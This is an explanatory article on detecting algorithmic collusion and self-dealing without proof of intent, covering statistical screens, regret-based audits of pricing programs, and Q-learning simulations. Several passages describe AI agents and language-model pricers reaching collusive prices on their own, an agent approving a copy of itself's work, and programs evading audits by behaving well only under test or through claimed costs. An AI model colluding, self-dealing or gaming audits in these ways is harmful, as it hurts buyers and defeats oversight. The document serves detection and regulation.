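# Detecting coordinated or self-dealing behaviour among algorithms without proof of intent or common ownership

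## What it means to detect coordination without intent or common ownership

Algorithms set prices in online shops, bid in auctions, trade securities and, increasingly, carry out tasks in groups. Detecting coordination among them means using data on their behaviour to work out whether programs that should act separately are in effect acting together, or whether one party is secretly on both sides of a deal. The methods come mostly from competition economics, where authorities have long looked for cartels (groups of firms that agree to fix prices or share out contracts), and from the surveillance of financial markets. Investigators in both fields usually hope to eventually find a document, a witness or an ownership record, but with algorithms there may be none of these.

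Suppose two online sellers offer competing products, and each sets its prices with a program whose only instruction is to maximize profit. The programs cannot send each other messages. Each uses only past prices and its own seller's revenue. After many rounds, both prices settle well above the competitive level. The owners say, truthfully, that they only wanted profit.

Researchers have produced this result in simulated markets. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a 2019 experiment with two copies of a simple learning program. Each copy learned by trial and error to answer a price cut with a much larger one, and the threat of a price war kept both prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents running on language models also reach high prices quickly and on their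 own.

### Why the usual proofs are missing

Cartel cases often begin with a confession. Many countries offer leniency, meaning a reduced penalty or none, to a cartel member that reports the others. *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), an OECD background note, ranks leniency as the most important way of finding cartels and reports that applications fell 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020. Leniency only works if somebody knows there is something to confess, and neither of the two owners above does.

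There is also no incriminating email. "The algorithms definitely are not having drinks with each other," the computer scientist Aaron Roth told Quanta Magazine. Investigators could instead read the instructions that the owners gave their programs, but these can mislead too. Fish and colleagues changed seemingly innocuous phrases in their agents' instructions and got substantially different degrees of overpricing. An investigator looking for an openly incriminating instruction could easily miss the phrase that affected prices.

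Common ownership can be hard to see. In many digital markets a bidder or trader appears only as an account name or a cryptographic address, and its *operator*, the person or organisation that runs it, may be unknown. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, studied auctions on the Ethereum blockchain in which bidders compete to assemble the next block of transactions, and traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators. Even when a shared owner is known, that can prove little. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, point out that firms whose large shareholders also own shares in their rivals have less reason to compete hard, even if no one ever discusses prices.

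This matters in law because American courts, in practice, look for evidence of an agreement. It also matters for anyone designing a test, who has to decide what the test should detect.

### Outcome, dependence and control

A detection method may test for a harmful outcome, for dependence between decisions, or for common control. People tend to treat these as the same thing because a classic cartel has the first two and sometimes the third.

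Harm is measured against a *competitive benchmark*, the price, bid or behaviour to expect if each party acted independently in its own interest. A *supra-competitive* price is one above that benchmark. Economists usually take the benchmark from a Nash equilibrium, a set of prices at which no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) calls this the usual gold standard. Chassang and Ortner say a single firm competes if its price maximises its current profit, given what the other firms are doing.

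*Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) uses a market in which a seller's sales fall with its own price and rise with its rival's. Suppose sales are 12, minus twice the seller's own price, plus the rival's price, and production costs nothing. A seller then maximises its own profit by charging (12 + *p*)/4 when its rival charges *p*. Two sellers who both do this end up charging 4 and earning 32 each. If they chose prices to maximise their joint profit, they would charge 6 and earn 36 each. But a seller who cuts its price from 6 to 4.50 while the rival stays at 6 earns 40.50, and the rival's profit falls to 27. So if both prices stay at 6 for months, there is reason to ask why neither seller cuts its price to earn more.

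Rivals may keep prices high through *explicit collusion*, in which they communicate and agree, or through *tacit collusion*, in which they watch and respond to one another without communicating or agreeing. Many economists use the word collusion only when a scheme rewards a firm for keeping its price high and punishes it for cutting. That definition may be too narrow. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved that near-monopoly prices can arise when one seller uses a standard learning algorithm and the other draws its prices from a fixed distribution, and so cannot punish a rival for cutting its price.

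Cho and Williams go further and remove every channel they can think of. Their firms look only at current profit and forecast each other's prices from past data. Occasionally, random shocks push both prices up together. Each firm's forecast then shifts towards its rival matching price increases, which makes a further increase look profitable. When the rival also raises its price, that seems to confirm the forecast. Prices climb to roughly the joint-monopoly level and later slide back. On a chart this resembles a cartel with occasional price wars. The neutral term for such a result is a *collusion-like outcome*, meaning one that an agreement among rivals would produce, whether or not they had an agreement.

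Harm can also occur without dependence or common control. If shoppers must spend time or money to visit each shop, every shop may charge the monopoly price, even when there are many shops and each decides alone. Chassang and Ortner cite this old result, the Diamond paradox, as a difficulty for definitions of collusion. Benchmarks also give conflicting results in this case. A test that compares prices with costs would flag the market because buyers pay far more than cost, but a test of best replies would pass it because no shop could gain by changing its price.

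Harmless dependence is common. When wholesale fuel prices rise, petrol stations raise their prices together, even under fierce competition. Analysts therefore try to remove the variation that public information explains and compare what is left, the *residuals*. Even these can move together without collusion. Xu and colleagues had language models bid in simulated auctions without exchanging messages, and found a small residual correlation, 0.053, between two deployments of the same model, against 0.0001 between different models. Such a correlation can be harmful, since bidders who shade their bids down on the same occasions can cost a seller money, but finding it does not establish a conspiracy or a shared operator.

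Common control can be harmless. If a trading company runs one program that trades wheat and another that trades electricity, and their decisions are unrelated, no one is worse off. Common control becomes a worry when it allows *self-dealing*, in which a party stands on both sides of a transaction that looks like a deal between strangers, or uses a position it holds on others' behalf to favour itself or its affiliates. One possible case is a firm whose buy order meets its own sell order, though how the rules treat such self-trades depends on the details. Another would be an AI agent (a system built on a language model that takes actions in pursuit of a goal) that checks other agents' work and approves whatever a copy of itself produced.

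### Screens, audits and what a flag is worth

Detection methods also differ in what they examine. A *screen* is a statistical test that an investigator runs over many markets or accounts to choose which deserve a closer look. An *audit* tests one identified algorithm or agent, which passes or fails. As *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) notes, the available tools depend on the information an authority has. It can screen with public prices alone, and it can audit if it has the seller's own data or the program itself. Hartline, Long and Zhang, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), propose an audit that works from data and does not require knowing the seller's intent. Even access to the program does not guarantee that an audit will detect misconduct. Chassang and Ortner recall Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software kept emissions low under test conditions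 but not on the road.

A flag from a screen is a reason to investigate, not a finding of guilt. In *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, Harrington and Imhof describe screening as a cheap way to find markets where a cartel may be present, but they acknowledge that a sudden jump in prices may come from a change in input costs or demand, which investigators must then rule out. The South African cement case shows the intended sequence. A screen gave the authority grounds for a dawn raid, the raid prompted firms to apply for leniency, and convictions followed. Screens also cannot distinguish explicit collusion from tacit collusion, which is lawful in most jurisdictions. The OECD (2013) listed this limit among the main difficulties of screening programmes.

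Caution is also needed because, when collusion is rare, even a fairly good test can flag more innocent markets than collusive ones. A test's *recall* is the share of collusive markets that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent markets that it flags. If 20 of 1,000 markets are collusive, a test with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 16 of the 20 collusive markets and 49 of the 980 innocent ones. Only 16 of its 65 flags, about one in four, are correct.

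A second test with the same error rates changes the results a great deal, provided its errors are independent of the first test's. The figures below include fractions because they are averages.

| Rule for flagging | Collusive markets flagged (of 20) | Innocent markets flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Both of two independent tests must flag | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
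| Both must flag, but half of the first test's false alarms recur | 12.8 | 24.5 | 34% |
| Either of two independent tests may flag | 19.2 | 95.6 | 17% |

Requiring two flags lets more than a third of the collusive markets escape detection, and most of the gain disappears if the tests share a weakness. For example, two price tests that both react to a jump in fuel costs will raise the same false alarms. A second test is therefore most useful when it draws on a different kind of evidence, such as account records if the first used prices.

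The same calculation in odds shows how far a flag is from proof. Before any test, the odds of collusion are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies them by 16, the recall divided by the false-positive rate, which raises them to about 0.3 to 1. A second independent flag raises them to about 5 to 1. Chassang and Ortner translate legal standards of proof very roughly into odds: 1 to 1 for an ordinary civil case, 2 to 1 for "clear and convincing" evidence, and 10 to 1 for a criminal conviction. Two flags would therefore meet the civil standard for showing that the market exhibits the conduct the tests look for, but that conduct may not be an offence if the law requires an agreement.

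Nobody knows the true base rate either. As Harrington and Imhof stress, we cannot infer from discovered cartels how many stay hidden. If 100 of the 1,000 markets were collusive, 64% of the single screen's flags would be right; if only 2 were, about 3% would be. For the same reason, a screen's overall accuracy in one study doesn't show how often its flags would be right elsewhere. In one study that Harrington and Imhof report, machine-learning screens classified 84% of 584 Swiss construction tenders correctly. If a screen had that accuracy for both collusive and competitive cases, and only 2% of cases were collusive, fewer than one flag in ten would be right. South Korea's competition authority ran into this problem in practice. According to the OECD, its automated bid-rigging system gave so many high scores that choosing cases to investigate became difficult, and the authority reworked it.

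Another remedy is to design tests that very rarely raise false alarms. Chassang and Ortner favour what they call *safe* tests, which a competitive firm passes with a probability approaching 1 as data accumulate, whatever the economic conditions in its market. However, a cartel also passes if competition could explain its behaviour.

Most tests produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the investigator chooses the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Researchers often summarise performance across all cut-offs by the *AUROC*, the chance that the test scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one. If two guilty markets score 7 and 4 and three innocent ones score 5, 2 and 1, the guilty market scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing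 tests, but it doesn't account for the base rate, so when guilty cases are rare, most of the cases flagged by a test with a high AUROC can still be innocent.

### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence on how well such methods work is uneven. A proof can show that a test must succeed or fail under stated assumptions, but not whether a real market meets them. In simulations, researchers can inspect the programs and force one to cut its price to observe the other's response, but the markets are small and artificial. Market records come from real markets, but researchers who use them can't see what the programs were doing. For example, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with two competing sellers. Margins rose where both sellers had switched to pricing software and did not change where only one had.

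Enforcement cases come closest to establishing who was guilty. However, they cover only the cartels that authorities caught, which were mostly run by people who talked to each other. A screen fitted to these cases may miss programs that coordinate in some other way. Experiments with AI agents address that gap directly, in settings the experimenters design. Incident reports describe agents operating outside designed settings, where the operator may be unknown. These reports are the least systematic evidence, and some of the basic questions they raise are unsettled. *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025), a note for the OECD, lists the attribution of liability and the implications of agentic AI as matters for future research.

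## Theory: auditing an algorithm from its own records

The audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* checks whether a pricing program kept missing out on profit, which an auditor can find out without having to establish intent. Suppose a program charges 6 and sells 50 units in each round of trading, but would have sold 80 at a price of 5. If a unit costs 2 to supply, the program earns 200 per round when it could have earned 240. This shortfall of 40 is its *regret*. If the regret persists for months, either the program sets prices poorly or something other than immediate profit is keeping the price at 6.

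To measure regret, the auditor needs a log that the program keeps while it is in use, but doesn't need the program's code, its owner's emails or its rivals' records.

### From the log to a verdict

In each round the program records the price it posted, the quantity it sold, and the probability with which it chose each available price. The auditor needs the probabilities to estimate what would have sold at the prices the program didn't post. Learning programs usually randomise a little to find out whether another price would do better. Suppose the program posts a price of 6 nine times in ten and 5 one time in ten, at random. The rounds at 5 are then a random sample of all rounds, so their sales show roughly what the program would have sold at 5 in the other rounds.

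A plain average can mislead if the probabilities change from round to round, so the auditor uses *inverse-probability weighting*. For each round, the auditor divides the sales at the posted price by the probability of posting that price, and enters zero for every other price. In the example, the program posts 5 in one round in ten, so 80 units sold at that price count as 800 in that round and zero in the other nine, for an average of 80. The estimate for any single round is far off, but the errors cancel over a long log. The method assumes that the program drew its prices with the probabilities it logged. Hartline, Long and Zhang think modern cryptography can enforce this.

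The auditor then computes *calibrated regret*, the extra profit the seller would have made by replacing each price it used with the best alternative to that price. For all the rounds at 6, the auditor finds the one price that would have earned the most in those same rounds. After doing this for every price, the auditor adds up the gains. For a seller with unit cost *c*, the average per round over *T* rounds is

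*R*(*c*) = max over σ of (1/*T*) Σₜ E[ (σ(*p*) − *c*) · *x*ₜ(σ(*p*)) − (*p* − *c*) · *x*ₜ(*p*) ]

Here *x*ₜ(*p*) is the quantity the seller would sell at price *p* in round *t*, given its rivals' prices, and E averages over the prices the program might have drawn. Each σ is a replacement rule, such as "post 5 in every round where the price was 6", and the maximum is taken over these rules to find the most profitable one.

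Treating each price separately matters when the seller knows something that the auditor doesn't. A hotel in a business district may charge 200 on weekdays and 120 at weekends. Without knowing why the prices differ, the auditor only needs to check that each was a good price in the rounds when the hotel charged it.

The auditor may not know the seller's cost either, so the auditor computes the regret for every cost in a permitted range and keeps the lowest figure. The auditor then adds a margin for error, which is larger when the log is short or the program rarely tried some of the prices. The seller passes if the total is at most twice a target level *r*. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most *r* will almost certainly pass, and one whose regret is at least 2*r* at every permitted cost will almost certainly fail. Neither result is guaranteed for any other seller.

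"Enough data" has a formula too. If there are *k* possible prices, the highest is *P*, the program gives every price a probability of at least *q* in every round, and the auditor accepts an error probability of α, it suffices to have

*T* ≥ 2 · ln(2*k*²/α) · (*kP*/*r*)² · (1/*q* + 1)²

With ten prices up to 1, a target regret of 0.05, a minimum probability of 1% and an error probability of 5%, this comes to about 6.8 billion rounds. Halving the target regret would quadruple the number of rounds.

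Any program can get the required randomness by occasionally posting a uniformly random price, but such prices cost money. The theorem on this modification caps the extra regret at *kq*, which is 0.1 in the example, twice the target. To guarantee regret within 0.05, even an otherwise perfect program would have to cut *q* to 0.5%, which raises the sufficient number of rounds to about 27 billion. These are worst-case guarantees, so shorter logs may be enough in practice. But Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, concede that the method needs so much data that it is mainly suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

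### Why low regret counts as competing

A seller with low regret is close to playing its best reply to the other sellers' prices, so it counts as competitive in Chassang and Ortner's sense, whatever its rivals do.

The auditor can therefore test one seller alone, because rivals affect the seller only through how much it can sell at each price, and its own log records this. The seller can also comply regardless of what its rivals do, because computer scientists have known since the 2000s how to build programs whose calibrated regret shrinks towards zero against any opponents.

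If every seller in the market has such a program, their prices approach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no seller could gain by changing any of its prices, given what that price implies about the other sellers' prices. It is looser than a Nash equilibrium because prices may move together. Hartline, Long and Zhang argue that any sensible test has to allow this, since competing hotels, for example, all see the same weekday demand.

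A later proof suggests that some dependence between prices is unavoidable. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* illustrates this with a player who has three options. They yield ½, −1 and 0 per round in the first half of the game, and −1, 1 and 0 in the second. Sticking to one option throughout would earn at most 0. A player without calibrated regret still averages at least ¼ per round, because it must take the first option while that is profitable and cannot stay with it for long afterwards. Its choices therefore carry useful information about its surroundings. The full theorem shows the same for a broad class of learning programs playing each other, though only in specially constructed games. The paper concludes that a ban on all implicit information exchange between algorithms would also cover programs that learn to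 compete. It favours tests on deployment data, with legal protection for programs that pass.

A failed audit does not establish collusion. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) compares a seller that deliberately commits to a high price, expecting its rivals to follow, with one that does not know whether its price is good. The two can look identical in the data, and both fail. Failing both is justified on the grounds that good pricing programs are readily available, so a profit-seeking firm has little reason to use a bad one. That seems fair for a large online retailer but is less convincing for a small shop, which may never collect a long enough log to pass.

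A deeper disagreement is over whether sellers may take their rivals' reactions into account. Cutting the price from 6 to 5 gains the seller 40 this round, but if the rival also cuts its price, the seller may lose more than that over the following weeks. A seller that holds its price at 6 for this reason is maximising its long-run profit, but it fails the audit. Hartline, Long and Zhang intend this result because they regard programs that learn to allow for rivals' reactions as a problem. Anyone who thinks that anticipating a competitor's response is ordinary business will find the standard too strict.

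The verdict also applies only to what the program actually did. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and the competitive one runs, the seller passes. Hartline and colleagues prove that observable data could not support any other kind of verdict.

### Costs that the auditor does not know

In the running example, the program had a regret of 40 because its unit cost was 2. Now suppose the seller claims that the cost is 4. The program then earns 50 × 2 = 100 at a price of 6 and would have earned 80 × 1 = 80 at 5, so the regret disappears. The two prices are equally profitable when 50 × (6 − *c*) = 80 × (5 − *c*), which gives a cost *c* of about 3.33. Any claimed cost above that makes 6 the better price.

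The cost the seller can claim also has an upper limit. If the seller would have sold 25 units at 7, then a cost above 5 would make 7 more profitable than 6, and the seller would have regret again. Only costs between 3.33 and 5 fit the seller's behaviour. An auditor can infer costs from prices and sales in this way, provided the seller is competing.

The seller doesn't even have to lie, because the auditor uses whichever permitted cost gives the lowest regret. If the range runs from 1 to 5, the program passes. If the auditor can show that the cost is at most 3, the lowest possible regret is 10, which is positive but well below the true regret of 40.

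Hartline and colleagues tested whether an honestly configured program could escape detection this way. They simulated two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 that chose among 19 prices between 0.05 and 0.95. Both sellers used a simple form of Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running score for each price, and tried a random price 1% of the time. The researchers ran 100 simulations of a million rounds each. In most, the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium.

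The estimated regret was about 0.012 at the seller's true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would have flagged the seller, while one who allowed costs up to 0.3 would have passed it. The program had the correct cost but found prices that would have been competitive for a seller with higher costs.

This comparison uses the estimated regret without the margin for error. With 19 prices and so little randomisation, the published formula gives a margin of about 150 at 95% confidence, although a seller can earn at most 0.85 per round. No seller could have passed the formal test on a log of that length. The experiment shows that the loophole exists, but also that the proven guarantees are too loose to be useful on logs of a realistic size.

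The regulator could narrow the range by investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry. If a seller buys its pricing software from a vendor, the regulator could also require the software to log the cost the seller enters, though the seller could still enter a false one.

### Prices that the seller never posts

The original audit only works if the program has some chance of choosing every price in every round. Many honest sellers don't meet this condition, since a shop may always charge 2.99 and never 3.00, or avoid prices it knows to be hopeless. The 2025 refinement makes it possible to audit such sellers by assuming the worst about the prices they never tried.

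A higher price does not normally increase sales, so the auditor can use lower prices to estimate the most that the program could have sold at a price it could not have posted in a given round. The auditor assumes that sales would have equalled those at the nearest lower price the program could have posted. If there was no such price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought. The regret calculated this way is the *pessimistic regret*, the highest regret that the log does not rule out.

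Suppose the available prices are 4, 5 and 6, and the seller never posts 5 but occasionally tries 4, where it sells 90 units. The auditor assumes it would also sell 90 at 5. With a cost of 2, the seller could then have earned 270 instead of 200, so its pessimistic regret is 70, although its true regret is still 40. If the seller had never tried 4 either and there were 100 potential buyers, the auditor would assume sales of 100 at 5. A seller therefore cannot pass the audit by refusing to experiment, but one that truly competes may fail for lack of evidence. Hartline and colleagues prove that, given enough data, no audit that reliably catches high regret can be more lenient than this one.

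They also show that if a program changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor doesn't need logged probabilities and can instead approximate them from the prices the program posted over a period. They leave open how an auditor would verify from the data that a program changes slowly enough.

### Markets that stay expensive although a seller passes

A more common and weaker measure, *best-in-hindsight regret*, compares the seller's profit with what the seller would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Many learning programs are designed to keep this measure low. An audit based on it would be easier, but would miss too much of the behaviour it should catch.

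Hartline, Long and Zhang give an example with two sellers. One charges everybody 0.66. The other can recognise customers who value neither product above 0.50, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned the second seller more, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. Calibrated regret reveals this because it is calculated separately for those rounds.

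The problem can arise without private information. Hartline and colleagues constructed a market with none, in which one seller steers another that uses a standard type of learning program. Both charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of the rounds. Both also earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, and in the long run neither has best-in-hindsight regret.

Calibrated regret also has a limit, because the near-monopoly prices that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues obtained without threats can arise even when the learning seller meets this stricter standard. The other seller only has to do at least as well as it would by pricing at random. Both sellers then share in the high profits, and in one version neither could gain by switching to a different program.

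An auditor who examined only the learning seller would correctly pass it, because it is responding well to a rival that charges high prices. Hartline and colleagues answer that the rival would fail, because its own calibrated regret does not vanish. The two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while prices stay supra-competitive. A pass is therefore evidence only about one seller's conduct, and the regulator has to audit every seller before drawing conclusions about the market. That may be impossible if one of them sets its prices by hand and keeps no log. In auctions, auditing every bidder separately can still miss coordination. Xu and colleagues prove that an audit lenient enough to pass honest but noisy bidders also passes some coordinated ones.

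### Other ways to examine a pricing program

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) recounts a 2018 proposal by the economist Joseph Harrington that authorities examine the code of pricing programs and test how they behave. Reading code is expensive, needs experts and may expose trade secrets. It also reveals little about a program built on a large neural network. Even simple code can be uninformative. Hartline points out that Q-learning programs can learn to punish price cuts although nothing in their source code mentions punishment.

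Code may still be worth reading to find out what information a program uses to set prices, which an inspector could do without understanding everything the program does with it. According to the 2026 paper, collusive outcomes depend strongly on this information when sellers update their prices at different times. A stricter form of code inspection would require each seller to submit a machine-checkable proof that its program obeys formal rules written by the regulator, but somebody would first have to express "does not collude" as a property of code.

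Testing on simulated inputs avoids the need to understand the code. The tester can feed the program a sudden price cut by a rival and see how it responds. But a modern pricing program may take in so many kinds of data that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and the real market may produce different ones. A seller could also make its program behave well only under test, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. So although these tests can expose a bad program, passing them doesn't prove that a program is good. The log-based audit avoids this weakness because it uses the inputs the program received in the market, but it can't be done until customers have paid the prices.

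Chassang and Ortner propose a *pricing wrapper*, a monitoring program that the seller attaches to its pricing program so that the combination has low regret. This could prevent overpricing instead of detecting it afterwards. However, the seller would have to let the wrapper interfere with its prices, and the regulator would need a way to verify that the wrapper is running.

An auditor who assumes more about the market needs much less data. Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, need only the sellers' prices and a measure of outside shocks to demand. They assume that competing sellers are usually close to a Nash equilibrium but miss it by a random amount drawn from a known type of distribution. The auditor finds the demand curves that make the observed prices look as close to equilibrium as possible, then tests whether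 the remaining gaps follow that type of distribution. If they don't, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the sellers are competing.

In simulations with two sellers, this test did not flag the competing pair in any of eight runs, with between 10 and 500 observations. It missed the colluding pair with 10 observations and caught it in all seven runs with 20 or more. These samples are far smaller than billions of rounds, but the evidence is thin, with only one run for each sample size. The simulated market also matched the regulator's assumptions closely. Demand was linear apart from some random noise, and the gaps in the competitive case followed the assumed distribution. The sellers had no production costs, so the simulations did not cover the problem of pretended costs. Unlike the regret audit, the test needs both sellers' prices, and its result applies to the pair. Hespanhol and Aswani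 stress that a rejection is evidence of collusion but not proof.

### What an AI agent would have to record

An auditor could in principle apply the regret audit to an AI agent that sets prices, because the agent's payoff is profit and it chooses from the same range of prices again and again. The probability that the agent would choose each price is harder to obtain. A language model writes its price as text, often after some reasoning, and the text doesn't show how likely the agent was to choose another price. The operator could run the same prompt many times to estimate these probabilities, or replace a small share of the agent's prices with random ones. Relying on past prices alone would be risky, because an agent that rereads its notes before every decision may abruptly change how it sets prices.

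Other tasks often have no agreed payoff, such as a number for how much better a code review would have been if the agent had approved a different change. Many tasks also happen only once, or change the options available later, so the auditor cannot compare choices round by round. Agents that are supposed to cooperate should not be maximising their own payoffs, so they would need a different measure of regret.

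Suppose an agent buys supplies for a company every day and keeps choosing an expensive supplier that its operator secretly controls. If the agent sometimes tries other suppliers at random and logs the probability of each choice, an auditor could estimate how much the company would have saved by buying elsewhere. That saving is the agent's regret, measured in the company's money. The regret may disappear if the supplier's profit counts as part of the payoff, so the auditor must first decide whose payoff the agent is supposed to serve.

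## Simulations: telling learned collusion from a failure to compete

A seller with persistently high regret fails the audit, but the audit doesn't show why its price is high. The seller's pricing program may have learned that its rival will respond to a price cut, or it may have failed to learn that a cut would be profitable. Researchers can look for the reason in a simulated market.

Most of this work uses Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it may face and a column for each price it may charge. Each cell estimates the total profit the program will earn if it charges that price in that situation and chooses well afterwards, with later profits counting for less. After each round the program updates the one cell it has just used:

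*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) · *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α · [π + δ · max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *p* the price charged, π the profit, and *s*′ the situation that follows. The discount factor δ sets how much the future counts, and the learning rate α sets how far one result shifts the estimate. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate for the current situation, but sometimes it explores by picking a price at random.

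### Two programs in one market

Most later work builds on or attacks the experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two sellers, each using a pricing program, offered similar products that cost 1 to supply. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.93. Each program could choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and stored only the two prices from the previous round, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The share of prices chosen at random began at 100% and fell towards zero. A session ended once the top-rated price in every row of both tables had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

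To measure the result, they used a *profit-gain index*:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A seller in this market earns about 0.223 per round at competitive prices and 0.338 at monopoly prices. The programs averaged an index of 0.85 in the main experiment, a profit of about 0.320, which is 44% above the competitive level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Small positive values are weak evidence of collusion, because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price, and two sellers charging the nearest price above it would score about 0.12.

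### The forced price cut

A high index doesn't show that the programs have learned to collude. A program may have tried low prices only while its rival was still choosing at random, so it may misjudge what a price cut would earn now. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning programs restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. Such programs cannot punish a rival for anything it did earlier, so their high prices look more like a mistake than collusion. The distinction matters because a firm would soon replace a program that was badly wrong, but would have no reason to replace one that had found a profitable way to avoid competing.

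Once the programs had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round and then let both follow their tables. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 in the next round, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In most cases, prices returned to their previous level after five to seven rounds. The cut raised the seller's immediate profit but lowered its total discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and then return to their earlier prices.

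Two further checks supported this reading. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than the coarse price list would explain. When the researchers lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered much less, the index fell to 0.16.

### Other explanations for the same prices

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs that operate batteries and also quickly reached seemingly collusive decisions. They argue that the cause may be imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. If so, a regulator can improve the outcome by changing how the programs learn. They show that enforcing decentralised learning or intervening during learning can work.

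Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza proposed a mechanism that needs no memory, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, describe as correlated estimation errors between programs that learn together. The market from Cho and Williams's example shows how this could work if the sellers can charge only 4 or 6. Each seller earns 32 when both charge 4, and 36 when both charge 6. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 40 and the other earns 24. Charging 4 is therefore better whatever the rival does. But if both programs happen to switch prices at about the same time, each mostly compares 36 with 32, and 6 looks like the better price.

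den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, attack the inference from the forced cut itself. They reduced the market to two prices so that they could analyse the possible strategies in full. They found that strategies with no reward or punishment in them can produce the same fall and recovery, and that a substantial share of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria. They also question whether any firm would use such a program. The version of *Artificial Collusion* that *Management Science* published in 2026 concludes that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective, and that a simple alternative pricing rule outperforms it. Both firms would also have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which in the authors' view suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

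A small change in how the programs learn can make the high prices disappear. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which programs also worked out what prices they had not charged would have earned, and updated their estimates for those prices too. Prices then became competitive. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that smarter programs will collude more, at least for programs like these.

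Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano's group accepts that some high prices are spurious, such as those that arise when programs start with overoptimistic estimates. The group still classes its own result as genuine collusion, because rivals respond to price cuts and because the outcome depends on how much the programs value the future. In its 2020 paper, the group also argues from the response to a small forced price cut. Both programs cut further before recovering, which a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not obviously do.

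*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also supports them. In its simulations, the punishment pattern appeared in every run that reached equilibrium play, and more consistently than in the original experiment. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if prices are high and a cut raises profit at once, then in equilibrium something has to offset that gain, so a later loss is almost guaranteed in the runs selected. The pattern also appeared in about 20% of the runs where the tested cut was profitable overall.

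### Punishment or just a way back

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then switched learning off so that each pair's tables stayed fixed. Their results matched the original. The rival lowered its price after the forced cut in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was not profitable in 92%.

They then forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival's response was much the same as after a price cut: its price fell and then recovered. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same market. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible situations led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so high prices would have returned after any disturbance. Programs with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained programs, so an investigator who saw only the recovery could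 mistake random numbers for a strategy.

The two teams agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Calvano and colleagues had already reported that in 92% of sessions prices returned to the same level from every starting point, and took this to mean that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede that the response to a price rise doesn't by itself rule out punishment. A cartel could have a rule that any departure from the agreed price, up or down, starts a price war.

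Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's stronger evidence comes from computing each seller's best possible plan against its rival's fixed table, including price cuts that last many rounds and allow for the rival's response. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the seller was earning. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could have earned more. The threat of a price war deters a seller that cuts its price once and then returns to its old strategy, but not one that plans ahead. They conclude that high prices persist because neither program tries the deviations that would be more profitable.

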